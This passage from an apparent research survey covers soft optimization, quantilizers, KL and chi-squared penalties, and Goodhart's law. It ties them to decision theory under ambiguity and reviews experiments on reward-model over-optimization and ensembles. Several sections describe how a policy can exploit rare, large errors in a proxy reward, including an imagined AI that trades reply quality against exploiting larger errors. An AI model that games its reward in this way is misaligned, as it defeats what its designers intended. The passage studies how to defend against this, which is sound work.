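The left side is the score of a policy under a KL penalty. The right side is its value in a game against an adversary who changes the rewards and is penalized for doing so. This has the form of variational preferences, with a penalty on implausible objectives instead of implausible probabilities. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that we can also replace the adversary's penalty with a limit, which allows any reward changes Δ for which E_B[exp(Δ/β)] is at most 1.

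A language model with two possible replies and β at 1 illustrates the game.

| | Ordinary reply | Unusual reply |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 90% | 10% |
| Reward | 0 | 2 |
| Probability under the best policy | 55% | 45% |
| Worst-case reduction in reward | −0.49 | 1.51 |
| Reward after the change | 0.49 | 0.49 |

After the worst-case change, both replies are worth the same. This is true of the best policy in general, because it sets β log(π(a)/B(a)) equal to U(a) minus a constant. Subtracting this amount from U(a) leaves the same constant for every action. The agent is willing to randomize because it is then indifferent between its actions, as players are between the moves they randomize over at equilibrium in a game. If one reply were still better after the adversary's move, the agent would gain by choosing it more often.

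Ortega and Lee described the adversary and the indifference in 2014 for single decisions with a KL penalty. In 2021, Eysenbach and Levine extended the idea to sequences of decisions with a bonus for randomness, and Husain and colleagues covered any convex penalty. Brekelmans and colleagues brought these results together and worked out the adversary's changes for a wider family of penalties, including half the chi-squared divergence. They illustrated the sequential case with a simulated agent that earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water.

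They also corrected a puzzling result, which suggested that agents trained with an entropy bonus (a bonus for randomness) are not robust even to the reward they trained on. With the bonus, the sum of exp(Δ(a)/β) over all actions must be at most 1, so the adversary has to raise every reward and cannot choose the original one. A KL penalty with a uniform base distribution leads to the same best policy, because the two objectives differ only by a constant, but that constant changes which rewards the adversary may choose. With the KL penalty, they include the original reward. A stronger penalty makes the agent robust to more changes but lowers its guaranteed value.

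Appel had asked what kind of uncertainty would make an agent follow a softmax rule, which gives each action a probability proportional to an exponential of its score. The duality shows that such an agent guards against changes in reward, Δ, for which the average of exp(Δ/β) is at most 1.

### Errors with heavy tails

The limit on the average of exp(Δ/β) is a strong assumption that large errors are rare. Under the base distribution, the probability of an error greater than *x* is at most exp(−*x*/β). If β is 1, a hidden loss above 10 can occur at most about once in 22,000 actions, and a loss above 100 less than once in 10⁴³. The quantilizer's assumption, with an average hidden cost of 0.005, allows a loss above 100 once in 20,000 actions. A quantilizer therefore protects against some rare, large errors that a KL penalty does not cover.

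A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For heavy-tailed errors, the average of exp(Δ/β) is infinite however large β is. The adversary would face an infinite penalty for introducing such errors, so the agent acts as though they could not happen.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that optimizing a reward can fail even when the policy stays close to the base distribution. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Let the reward be the true utility plus an error. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that distribution. If the true utility is also light-tailed, then as the divergence approaches zero,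 the expected utility of these policies becomes no higher than that of the base distribution.

The construction raises the probability of a few outputs with enormous errors. Suppose that under the base distribution the error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*², so one output in 10¹² has an error above a million. A policy that produces such outputs once in 10,000 times, and otherwise follows the base distribution, gains at least 100 in average reward, while its KL divergence is only about 0.0017. If the probability of exceeding *t* were exp(−*t*) instead, the same change would have a divergence of about 100. With heavy tails, a policy can get the same gain in reward from ever larger and rarer errors, and its divergence shrinks towards zero as it does so.

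Real language models have a limited number of possible outputs, so no error can be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat an error as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed pattern up to that point. They also note that the policies in their proof are only some of those that score highly. Training with a fixed penalty might produce a different policy, with a large divergence and perhaps high true utility. Bounding the reward prevents this kind of failure. The two reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, but future ones might not be.

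Kwa and colleagues are more pessimistic about setting a fixed limit on the divergence. They imagine an AI that can adjust the true quality of its replies, how often it exploits errors in the reward, and how large those errors are. To raise the reward further within the limit, it can exploit larger errors and offset the added divergence by exploiting them less often or by lowering quality. Once the average reward is large, lowering quality sacrifices less reward for the same reduction in divergence, so they expect true utility to end up near that of the original model.

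The result is much better if the error and the true utility are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true utility has no upper limit. Reducing the penalty towards zero then raises true utility without limit. Independence is a demanding condition, since a reward model may make its largest mistakes about the worst replies. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate it, and report that the result is false under the obvious weaker conditions.

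Heavy-tailed errors can also be a problem for quantilizers. A quantilizer with a very small *q* accepts only actions whose reward exceeds a high threshold, a kind of selection that Kwa and colleagues also study. If the error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true utility of the selected actions approaches that of the base distribution as the threshold rises, because almost every action that passes does so because of a large error. Taylor's guarantee still holds, since it requires only a finite average hidden cost, but it weakens as *q* falls, and with such errors the quantilizer eventually does no better than imitation. A KL penalty can fail at any strength when errors are heavy-tailed, whereas a quantilizer still has a useful guarantee if *q* is not too small relative to the average error.

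### How the two problems correspond

Soft optimization can be formally connected to maxmin expected utility by treating each objective that the designers might have meant as a state of the world, and each action as an act whose outcome in that state is its value under that objective. The set of priors contains every probability distribution over these objectives. A policy's lowest expected value over this set is its value under the objective where it does worst, because an average of its values under several objectives cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule therefore ranks policies exactly as the derivation of the quantilizer does.

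| Choice under ambiguity | Soft optimization |
|---|---|
| Unknown contents of the urn | Unknown true objective |
| Set of priors | Set of possible objectives |
| Worst prior for a bet | Worst objective for a policy |
| Hedging by mixing bets | Randomizing over actions |
| Penalty on implausible distributions | Charge for changing the reward |

Here, the AI hedges by randomizing. Suppose two plans both have a proxy score of 10. The designers know that one is worth 10 and that the other has a hidden fault that makes it worth 0, but they don't know which is which. Each plan is worth 0 in the worst case, but tossing a coin between them guarantees an expected value of 5, whichever plan is faulty. The AI would prefer the coin toss to a third plan with a known value of 4, although it would prefer that third plan to either of the first two alone. The coin works like Raiffa's coin for the bets on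 red and yellow. It provides a hedge because the proxy is fixed, so its faults are already in place before the toss.

Randomizing can also be useful when the doubt is about the world. Delage and Saif study this in *Measuring the Value of Randomized Solutions in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), a paper from the field of operations research that protects decisions against uncertain probability distributions. Elsewhere in that field, the decision-maker usually picks one option, and randomizing is optional. But a soft optimizer with a continuous range of actions has to randomize, because the proxy could be completely wrong about any single action.

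Appel's version of soft optimization is closer to Ellsberg's urn example than Taylor's is, because in Appel's version V may be higher or lower than U. A Bayesian who thinks errors in either direction are equally likely and equally large for every action would maximize the proxy, but the worst-case agent still quantilizes.

The KL penalty differs from Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences in whose choices the entropy term limits, although both use relative entropy and lead to an exponential formula. Hansen and Sargent penalize nature for departing from the reference distribution Q, whereas the KL penalty penalizes the agent for departing from B. We can use the KL penalty without thinking that B is an inaccurate description of anything. The doubt concerns the reward, and it appears only when we rewrite the penalty as a game.

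| | Hansen and Sargent | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution | Nature, to lower the agent's value | The agent, to raise its own value |
| What the entropy measures | Distance of the true odds from the model | Distance of the policy from the base distribution |
| Resulting value | −θ log E_Q[exp(−u/θ)] | β log E_B[exp(U/β)] |

In the earlier example, one reply has a reward of 0 and a probability of 90%, and the other has a reward of 2 and a probability of 10%, so the average reward is 0.2. The value is 0.49 if the agent chooses the probabilities under a KL penalty with β = 1, but 0.09 if nature chooses them under Hansen and Sargent's formula with θ = 1.

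Quantilizers also mirror a form of worst-case choice. Antil, Bustos and colleagues (2026) give conditional value-at-risk as an example of worst-case choice over a set of probability distributions. At the 90% level, this measure is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. It is also the highest average loss under any distribution that makes no case more than ten times as likely as the model predicts. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 takes the best 10% of actions instead and makes each one ten times as likely as it was.

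An AI may therefore need both kinds of caution. A KL penalty or a quantilizer can protect it against some errors in its objective, but neither adds uncertainty to its predictions about what its actions will do. If its model of the world is unreliable, so are the scores it gives to actions. We could count the resulting scoring errors as further errors in U, but the base distribution limits them only if the model predicts the results of ordinary actions well. Otherwise the AI would also have to consider a set of probability distributions over the results of its actions, as the ambiguity-averse agents do.

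## The Bayesian case against soft optimization

A Bayesian can accept the derivation of the quantilizer and still see no reason to build one. If the designers know that high proxy scores often come with hidden harms, they can include this knowledge in the AI's probabilities and let it maximize expected true value. Holding back any further would count the same risk twice, the same complaint that Ellsberg's imagined Bayesian made about cautious choosers.

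### How selection turns noise into overestimates

Goodhart's law can apply even to a proxy that is right on average. Suppose each action's proxy score is its true value plus a random error with a mean of 0. If an agent picks an action before seeing the scores, that action's score is correct on average. But an agent that maximizes the proxy chooses after seeing them, and an action is more likely to score highest if its error is positive.

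For example, suppose true values and errors both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The highest-scoring of ten actions has an average score of 2.18 but an average true value of only 1.09. With 1,000 actions, these averages rise to 4.58 and 2.29. The wider search still finds a better action on average, but the score overstates that action's true value by about twice as much.

The *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, calls this regressional Goodhart. It is the mildest form of the problem. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy stops tracking the true value at scores far beyond those anyone has checked.

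### Correcting the scores

The Bayesian remedy is to replace each score with the expected true value given that score, then choose the action for which this is highest. With normal distributions and a mean true value of 0, the corrected value is

score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of the error)

If true values have a variance of 1, two actions might compare as follows.

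| Proxy score | Error variance | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 × 1/10 = 0.5 |

The Bayesian takes the first action, and a proxy maximizer takes the second.

If the prior is right, the Bayesian agent won't be predictably disappointed. The scores determine which action it chooses, and it ranks actions by their expected true value given those scores, so its estimate for the chosen action matches the result on average, however many actions it compares. In the example with ten actions, it lowers the best score from 2.18 to 1.09, which is the value it gets on average.

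When all the errors have the same variance, the correction multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. The Bayesian then chooses the same action as the proxy maximizer but expects less from it. Soft optimization would lower the average true value. Drawing at random from the top two of the ten actions, for example, gives 0.90, compared with 1.09 for always choosing the top one.

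The correction matters more when some scores are less reliable than others. The AI Safety Camp team tested an example in which the typical size of the error varied between actions and was hidden from the agent. True values lay between −0.5 and 0.5, so a score of 3 had to be mostly error and revealed almost nothing about the true value. The expected true value was highest at moderate scores and fell back towards 0 at very high ones. Here a Bayesian with the right prior would be more careful than a quantilizer, because it would choose an action with a moderate score, while the quantilizer might still pick one with a very high score.

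### Knowledge left out of the model

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that many apparent failures of this kind come from knowledge the designers left out. He imagines a robot that thinks there is a 50.1% chance that its designers want it on a left-hand square and a 49.9% chance that they want it on a right-hand one. It goes left and stays there. Someone who wanted the robot on the right could have agreed to this policy before learning which objective would be more probable, even though it looks reckless. Moving back and forth between the squares would waste turns.

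A worst-case agent would toss a coin to choose its square, which guarantees an average of 0.5 per turn after it arrives. The Bayesian averages 0.501, so the guarantee lowers the average by only 0.001. But if the robot were 90% sure about the left-hand square, the Bayesian would average 0.9 and the coin would still give 0.5.

According to Armstrong, people fear single-minded optimization because they know things about human values that the example omits. One is that values have diminishing returns, so a world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. If each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the last, the robot keeps returning to both squares. Compromises may also be available. If a third square is worth 0.7 under the left-hand objective and 0.5 under the right-hand one, its average value is 0.6, so the robot goes there. Finally, a prior that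 favours simple objectives gives complicated human values too little weight. Armstrong considers this the hardest of these omissions to fix.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example that shows how much such repairs can achieve. It builds on a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which a proxy covers only some of the features that matter. Suppose the value of the world is its happiness *x* plus its beauty *y*. Neither can be below 0, and limited resources require 2^*x* + 2^*y* to be at most 20. The world starts with 3 of each, so its value is 6. An AI that maximizes happiness alone takes all the resources from beauty, which lowers the world's value to about 4.25.

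Neth mostly leaves uncertainty aside, but it is easy to add. Suppose the AI gives some probability to beauty mattering as much as happiness, and the rest to beauty not mattering at all.

| Probability that beauty matters | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 10% | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 50% | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 100% | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

At even odds, the AI recovers nearly all the available value, which supports Armstrong. But at 10%, it makes the world worse than it was before. The remedy also works only if the designers have thought of beauty and have a way to measure it.

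### What happens when the prior is wrong

Armstrong wrote that if people account properly for all their uncertainty, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all". Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI, had made a similar claim about regressional Goodhart but withdrew it. He argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) that a weighted average of several slightly wrong objectives is also slightly wrong. It may withstand more optimization before it fails, but he sees no reason to expect it to withstand unlimited optimization.

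A Bayesian agent avoids predictable disappointment only if its prior is right. Suppose the agent in the two-action example wrongly believes that both errors have a variance of 1. It then estimates the actions at 1.5 and 2.5 and chooses the second, but gets 0.5 on average. A record of past results could expose the mistake if the agent had often taken such actions. Demski therefore thinks that calibrated learning, which adjusts estimates until they match results on average, can largely deal with regressional Goodhart. But it offers little protection for extreme actions that nobody has tried, which a powerful optimizer often prefers.

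Many guarantees for Bayesian learning also assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Bayes's rule moves probability among the hypotheses the agent already has. If all of them are false, the agent's beliefs may never settle, however much evidence it sees. Demski expects that an AI's hypotheses will normally all be false, because the AI is a small part of the world it has to model. Armstrong replied that he defines human preferences as the output of a procedure that constructs them from observations, so the right objective is among the hypotheses by definition. Demski was not convinced, partly because he doubts that people have an exact utility function.

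Even if the true objective is on the list, the AI may sacrifice it, for example if it has a probability of 40% and several false objectives that agree with each other share the other 60%.

| | True objective (40%) | False objectives (60%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Plan B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.58 |

The AI chooses plan A, which is worthless. A probability of 40% only sets the rate at which the AI trades the true objective against the others, and doesn't guarantee that 40% of the resources go to it. Demski's first estimate is that an objective needs a probability above one half to be guaranteed any consideration.

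Armstrong answered that this assumes the true value falls gradually as the AI takes resources away. If losing something essential were a disaster, so that plan A scored −1 on the true objective, its expected value would be only 0.20 and the AI would choose plan B. Demski agreed that further assumptions are needed. He suggested that plausible objectives may overlap because they all have to fit the same evidence about people, but he did not think this overlap would be quite enough.

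Designers might respond by giving the AI a distribution over possible priors. The AI Safety Camp team thinks this leads to a regress. The agent's estimated beliefs are a proxy for ideal beliefs, so if the agent maximizes according to them, Goodhart's law applies again, this time to the beliefs. A distribution over belief distributions would be another estimate with the same weakness. The team suspects that extra levels add nothing, because a well-made estimate should already include everything the agent knows.

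The regress shows that some errors will escape correction, but not that soft optimization would reduce them. The team had not finished testing whether it does. An agent with a wrong prior may still do better by maximizing than by choosing at random from its top actions, as when the error variances are equal.

### Ideal agents and bounded ones

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who works on AI and existential risk, thinks that much of the dispute about ambiguity aversion comes from using "rational" for two kinds of agent. A fully rational agent would have a single probability distribution and no ambiguity aversion. But ambiguity aversion can be a very useful rule of thumb for a bounded agent, which has limited time and computing power. Such an agent may also reasonably leave a probability as a range, such as 10% to 20%, and work out a more precise figure only if the decision depends on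 it.

A bounded agent should not always copy an ideal one, even where it knows what the ideal agent would do. Cotton-Barratt gives an example from tax theory. By a well-known theorem, the best possible tax schedule has a top marginal rate of zero, but a government that cannot calculate the rest of that schedule has little reason to adopt this one feature. Similarly, an AI that maximizes exactly with a rough prior uses probabilities as an ideal agent would, but lacks the probabilities that make this a good idea.

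Neth reaches a similar conclusion about the axioms of decision theory. An AI that maximizes a bad proxy can satisfy all of them, so coherence does not make it safe. He suggests "chill optimization", which means pursuing a proxy until true value starts to fall, then stopping to look for a better one. The designers need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. Suppose the AI that cares only about happiness begins by using spare resources, which raises happiness from 3 to 3.58 without reducing beauty. Beyond that point, further gains in happiness reduce beauty enough to lower true value. Stopping there gives a true value of 6.58, slightly more than the result for the Bayesian who thought beauty had an even chance of mattering.

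Neth points out that people may not notice the decline in time. The harm may be delayed, hard to measure or caused by something else. The AI must also let people switch it off. These conditions are more realistic for a public policy that officials review each year than for an AI whose first serious mistake could be irreversible.

### Choosing adversaries instead of priors

Two years before his exchange with Armstrong, Demski (2017) proposed in *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* that designers assume an adversary with limited power to mislead the AI about its objective. He argued that using a probability distribution over objectives instead only moves the problem to getting that distribution right. A commenter replied that finding a suitable class of adversaries is probably not much easier than finding a suitable class of objectives to be uncertain about.

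The earlier quantilizer example, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, offers a test. Designers who estimate the average hidden cost of human behaviour at 0.005 choose a *q* of 0.1 and expect a guaranteed value of 0.90.

| True average hidden cost | Guarantee with *q* = 0.1 | Best possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.55 |

If the designers' estimate is too low by a factor of four, they lose little, but if it is too low by a factor of twenty, they do worse than if the AI had imitated people, which would guarantee 0.40. They need only this estimate and a base distribution, and do not have to know which actions are faulty. A Bayesian needs a view about the errors of each high-scoring action, and a single mistake about the top one can lead to a very large loss.

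The commenter is right, however, that the argument depends heavily on the choice of adversary, since limiting the largest error instead of the average one turns the quantilizer into a maximizer. The designers must also decide whether the limit applies to single actions or whole plans. Another comment on Demski's proposal raised the problem of long sequences. If an AI makes 100 decisions in a row and quantilizes each one with a *q* of 0.9, it can make some sequences nearly 38,000 times as likely as they are under the base distribution. To keep a useful guarantee for the whole sequence, it has to stay very close to human behaviour.

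Statisticians face the same choice when they doubt their models. In *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) let a researcher specify which features of a model to trust, and use one number to represent how much the researcher fears that the rest is wrong. Because this number may be hard to choose, they look for simple rules that work reasonably well across different levels of concern. One of their results favours the Bayesian side. If the researcher has no trusted features and the penalty for a wrong estimate is its squared error, the standard maximum likelihood estimate remains the best in large samples. A general fear of being wrong, without information about where the model is likely to fail, does not change the answer, much as doubt about the proxy did not change the Bayesian's choice when the error variances were equal.

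### Decision theory when every model may be wrong

Most models of ambiguity aversion assume that the truth is somewhere in the agent's set of priors. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) separates this from misspecification, where the agent admits that all its models may be false. A theory for the second case comes from Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*. Their agent has a set Q of models that it takes seriously, such as rival climate models, but it also considers other distributions, with a penalty for their distance from the nearest model in Q:

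V(f) = the minimum over all P of EU(f, P) + the lowest value of c(P, M) over all models M in Q

Here c(P, M) is the distance from M to P. As before, an infinite penalty outside the set gives maxmin, so maxmin is the rule of someone who is cautious about which model is right but trusts that one of them is. A Bayesian who has a single model and fears it is wrong uses the same formula with only that model in Q, which gives Hansen and Sargent's multiplier rule.

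In the urn example, suppose the agent's models allow 20 to 40 red balls, and the penalty is 10 times the relative entropy.

| | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts that one model is right | 3.33 | 2.22 | 5.56 | 6.67 |
| Fears that all are wrong | 2.37 | 1.51 | 4.33 | 5.47 |

The agent chooses f1 and f4 in both cases, but in the second it also assigns a lower value to the bets with known odds. This is excessive for an urn that certainly holds 30 black balls, but it makes more sense for climate policy, where the models may be wrong even where they all agree.

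Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues offer their rule as advice, not a description of behaviour. Their argument for it uses the Caution axiom, which is as demanding here as in the earlier derivation of maxmin. A more general version drops that axiom, so an agent can average over its models like a Bayesian and still guard against each of them being wrong. In their main example, the agent commits to a complete plan at the start, so the example avoids the problem of plans that change when information arrives.

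Fear of misspecification can also make compromise harder. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza 2025) studies a planner who acts for people with different beliefs and worries that all those beliefs are distorted. Under one standard way of respecting people's shared preferences, the planner adopts one person's beliefs and never averages them. Averaging becomes possible again only under restrictive conditions, including that people want different things and share some beliefs.

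The theory helps an AI with a doubtful objective if the prior gives a real danger too little weight. Suppose an action is worth 10 unless the proxy has a certain fault, in which case it is worth −90, and a safe alternative is worth 8. If the prior gives the fault a probability of 1%, the first action has an expected value of 9, and a Bayesian takes it. An agent that penalizes departures from this prior at 20 times the relative entropy values the first action at −8.12 and takes the safe alternative.

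But if the prior gives the fault zero probability, the cautious agent values the action at 10 and takes it too. The penalty in Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' rule is infinite for any distribution that allows something all the models treat as impossible. Dropping an axiom removes this restriction, but the designers would still have to include the fault among the possible states. A quantilizer's guarantee covers even a fault that nobody has thought of, if the designers are right about the average hidden cost.

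## Experiments with averaged, worst-case and regularized rewards

How well a worst-case rule protects an AI depends on the errors its proxy makes. Researchers have tested this on language models, mostly with a design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A large "gold" reward model stands in for the true objective. It compares pairs of answers, and a smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these comparisons. The researchers then optimize a language model against the proxy and track the gold score. The proxy score keeps rising, but the gold score often rises for a while and then falls, which they call over-optimization.

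Two common ways to optimize a proxy score are best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling, the simple substitute for a quantilizer, draws n answers from the language model and returns the one with the highest score. Even when n is 12,500, the KL divergence from the original model is only about 8.4. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can move it much further from the original.

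This design can show which of two rules gives better results under a particular proxy's errors, but not that an ideally rational agent would use the winning rule, because a Bayesian with a better prior might have done better still. Most of the language models in these experiments are also small by current standards, with between 360 million and 3 billion parameters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula relating performance to the amounts of optimization and preference data fits the results closely (R² of 97% to 99%). But a much stronger system might find errors that these models never find, including errors in the gold model.

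### Average or minimum

The closest test of expected utility against maxmin uses an ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same job. Each model is one guess at the true objective. Averaging their scores amounts to expected utility with equal probability on each guess. The worst-case alternative, which corresponds to maxmin, uses the lowest score any model gives each answer.

This alternative is the maxmin rule when used to choose a single answer, but it is stricter than maxmin when used to train a policy, because the worst case can use a different model for each answer. The hedging that makes randomizing attractive to a worst-case agent therefore adds no value under this rule, and the earlier coin toss between two plans, one of them faulty, would be worth 0 instead of 5.

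*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested both rules on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble contained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the gold model's labels, since human raters often disagree at least that much.

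With proxies of 44 million parameters and best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when some labels were flipped. With these noisy labels, maximizing the average score led to over-optimization, but maximizing the minimum did not. A third rule, which subtracts a multiple of the five scores' variance from their average, also avoided the problem. In reinforcement learning with noisy labels, the variance among the proxies' scores grew about 2.5 times when the language model trained on their average, but only by about 20% under the third rule. Coste and colleagues think this hints that averaging lets the language model exploit any proxy that overrates an answer. This is evidence against averaging five similar networks, a crude substitute for a Bayesian prior.

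Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got a different result with human preference data. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, turned them into reward models, and used these to pick the best of 64 summaries or 32 chat replies. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen answer to one from the original language model.

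| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Average of five | Minimum of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.6% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

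Taking the minimum score does best only for summaries with the smallest models. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that individual scores vary too much in that case. This fits the earlier experiment, in which the minimum did well with small proxies and noisy labels. With more reliable models, taking the minimum seems to discard useful information.

Another weakness of the minimum is that it can depend on arbitrary constants in the scores. Reward models trained on comparisons learn only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so each model can add its own constant to all its scores for that prompt. These constants do not affect how the average ranks the answers, but they can change which model gives the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues had to adjust the training to keep the scores comparable.

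A newer comparison found almost no difference between using the judges' minimum score and using their average. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, had five judge models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test. The minimum picked a correct answer for 13 problems, the average for 12 and the best single judge for 9. The model that wrote the answers had only 360 million parameters and got about 3% of them right, so this test could easily have missed a real difference between the rules. Across all possible groups of these judges, accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with all five than with one.

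Some researchers still prefer the minimum. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses it with an ensemble that needs less compute because its members share most of one network. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses it in a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model.

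Designers can also choose a reward between the average and the minimum. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) applies Hansen and Sargent's formula to the scores from an ensemble, with β in place of θ and equal weight on each model. A very large β gives the average, and a β close to 0 gives the minimum. If eight of ten models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at 0, the average is 1.6. The formula gives 1.18 when β is 1 and 0.16 when β is 0.1. Subtracting the variance divided by 2β from the average gives the same result when the scores follow a normal distribution, but can be very inaccurate otherwise. Here it gives 1.28 when β is 1 and −1.6 when β is 0.1, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The paper does not test the formula in an experiment.

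### Errors that every model shares

Neither rule helps much when all the models make the same mistake, which is a case of misspecification. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, about half of the chat replies were lists after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, compared with about 8% of replies in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The individual reward models encouraged the same habits, so taking the lowest score would not have prevented them.

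*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the same point for averages. As an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the resulting policy approaches the best policy. If the models share a bias, it approaches the best policy for the biased reward instead.

Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement among judges cannot reveal a shared error. Suppose every judge overrates long answers by one point. Their scores are then exactly what they would be if long answers really were one point better, so only outside evidence, such as checked solutions, can expose the mistake. They also estimate how much the judges' errors overlap. If the errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, then J judges are worth

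J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In one of their tests, four judges were worth only about 1.5. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56, and at that level no number of judges would be worth more than 1.8.

More varied models help somewhat. Eisenstein and colleagues found that, with the largest reward models, averaging five that they had pretrained separately won 90.0% of the summary comparisons, compared with 87.3% for averaging five that shared their pretraining.

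### What KL penalties achieved

A KL penalty needs only one reward model. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the original model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. Stopping training early would therefore have worked about as well.

Coste and colleagues could prevent over-optimization with a KL penalty alone, but only at a strength of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. When they combined the penalty with the minimum or the variance rule, a strength of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the score.

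The best strength depends on how good the reward model is. The next table shows the larger reward model's scores for summaries after reinforcement learning by Eisenstein and colleagues. The small reward models have 220 million parameters and the large ones 3 billion.

| Strength of KL penalty | One small model | Average of five small | One large model | Average of five large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
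| 0.01 | −1.78 | −0.82 | 1.73 | 2.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.37 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.74 | −0.74 |

With small reward models, a weak penalty leads to over-optimization and a strong one prevents improvement. With large reward models, the weakest penalty gives the best score. Ensembles make little difference under strong penalties, because the language model barely changes. These scores may overstate how well weak penalties work, because the model that scored the summaries was trained on the same human data as the proxies. Scoring by a separate language model that was not trained on this data showed more over-optimization.

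### Chi-squared penalties and worst-case training

A chi-squared penalty grows faster than a KL penalty when an action becomes much more likely than before. Raising an action's probability from 0.1% to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.014 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.081. Raising it from 0.1% to 10% gives 0.37 and 9.8.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compared the two penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose treatment, and in training a language model. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was a short total commute. The paper also replaces the usual form of penalty, which compares the actions that two policies take in each situation, with one that compares how often they reach each situation and take each action there. This matters because a small change in behaviour can lead an AI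 into situations that its designers never checked.

The new measure led to higher true reward in all four settings. Chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to their strength than KL penalties and often gave higher true reward. But Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose a setting for their method. Designers who do not know the true reward could not do this.

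Liu and colleagues train directly against the worst true reward that has a given correlation *r* with the proxy under the base policy. If the proxy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under that policy, a new policy π is guaranteed to change the true reward by at least

*r* × E_π[U] − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − E_π[U]²)

standard deviations, where U is the proxy and χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. For a policy with an average proxy score of 1 and a divergence of 5, the guarantee is a gain of 0.03 if the correlation is 0.9. If the correlation is 0.4, the policy could lose as much as 1.43.

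In tests on five tasks, including the four above, this method had better worst-case results than the earlier chi-squared method and similar true reward. The better worst-case results are weak evidence of robustness, because the method trains for exactly that worst case. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, Liu and colleagues also scored the policies on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several levels of correlation. Worst-case training had the highest average and the least variation over much of that range of correlations. This is better evidence, though the rewards still came from the kind of set that the method assumes. Part of the improvement came from estimating the chi-squared penalty more accurately, rather than from the decision rule, since the more accurate estimate also made the earlier method more robust.

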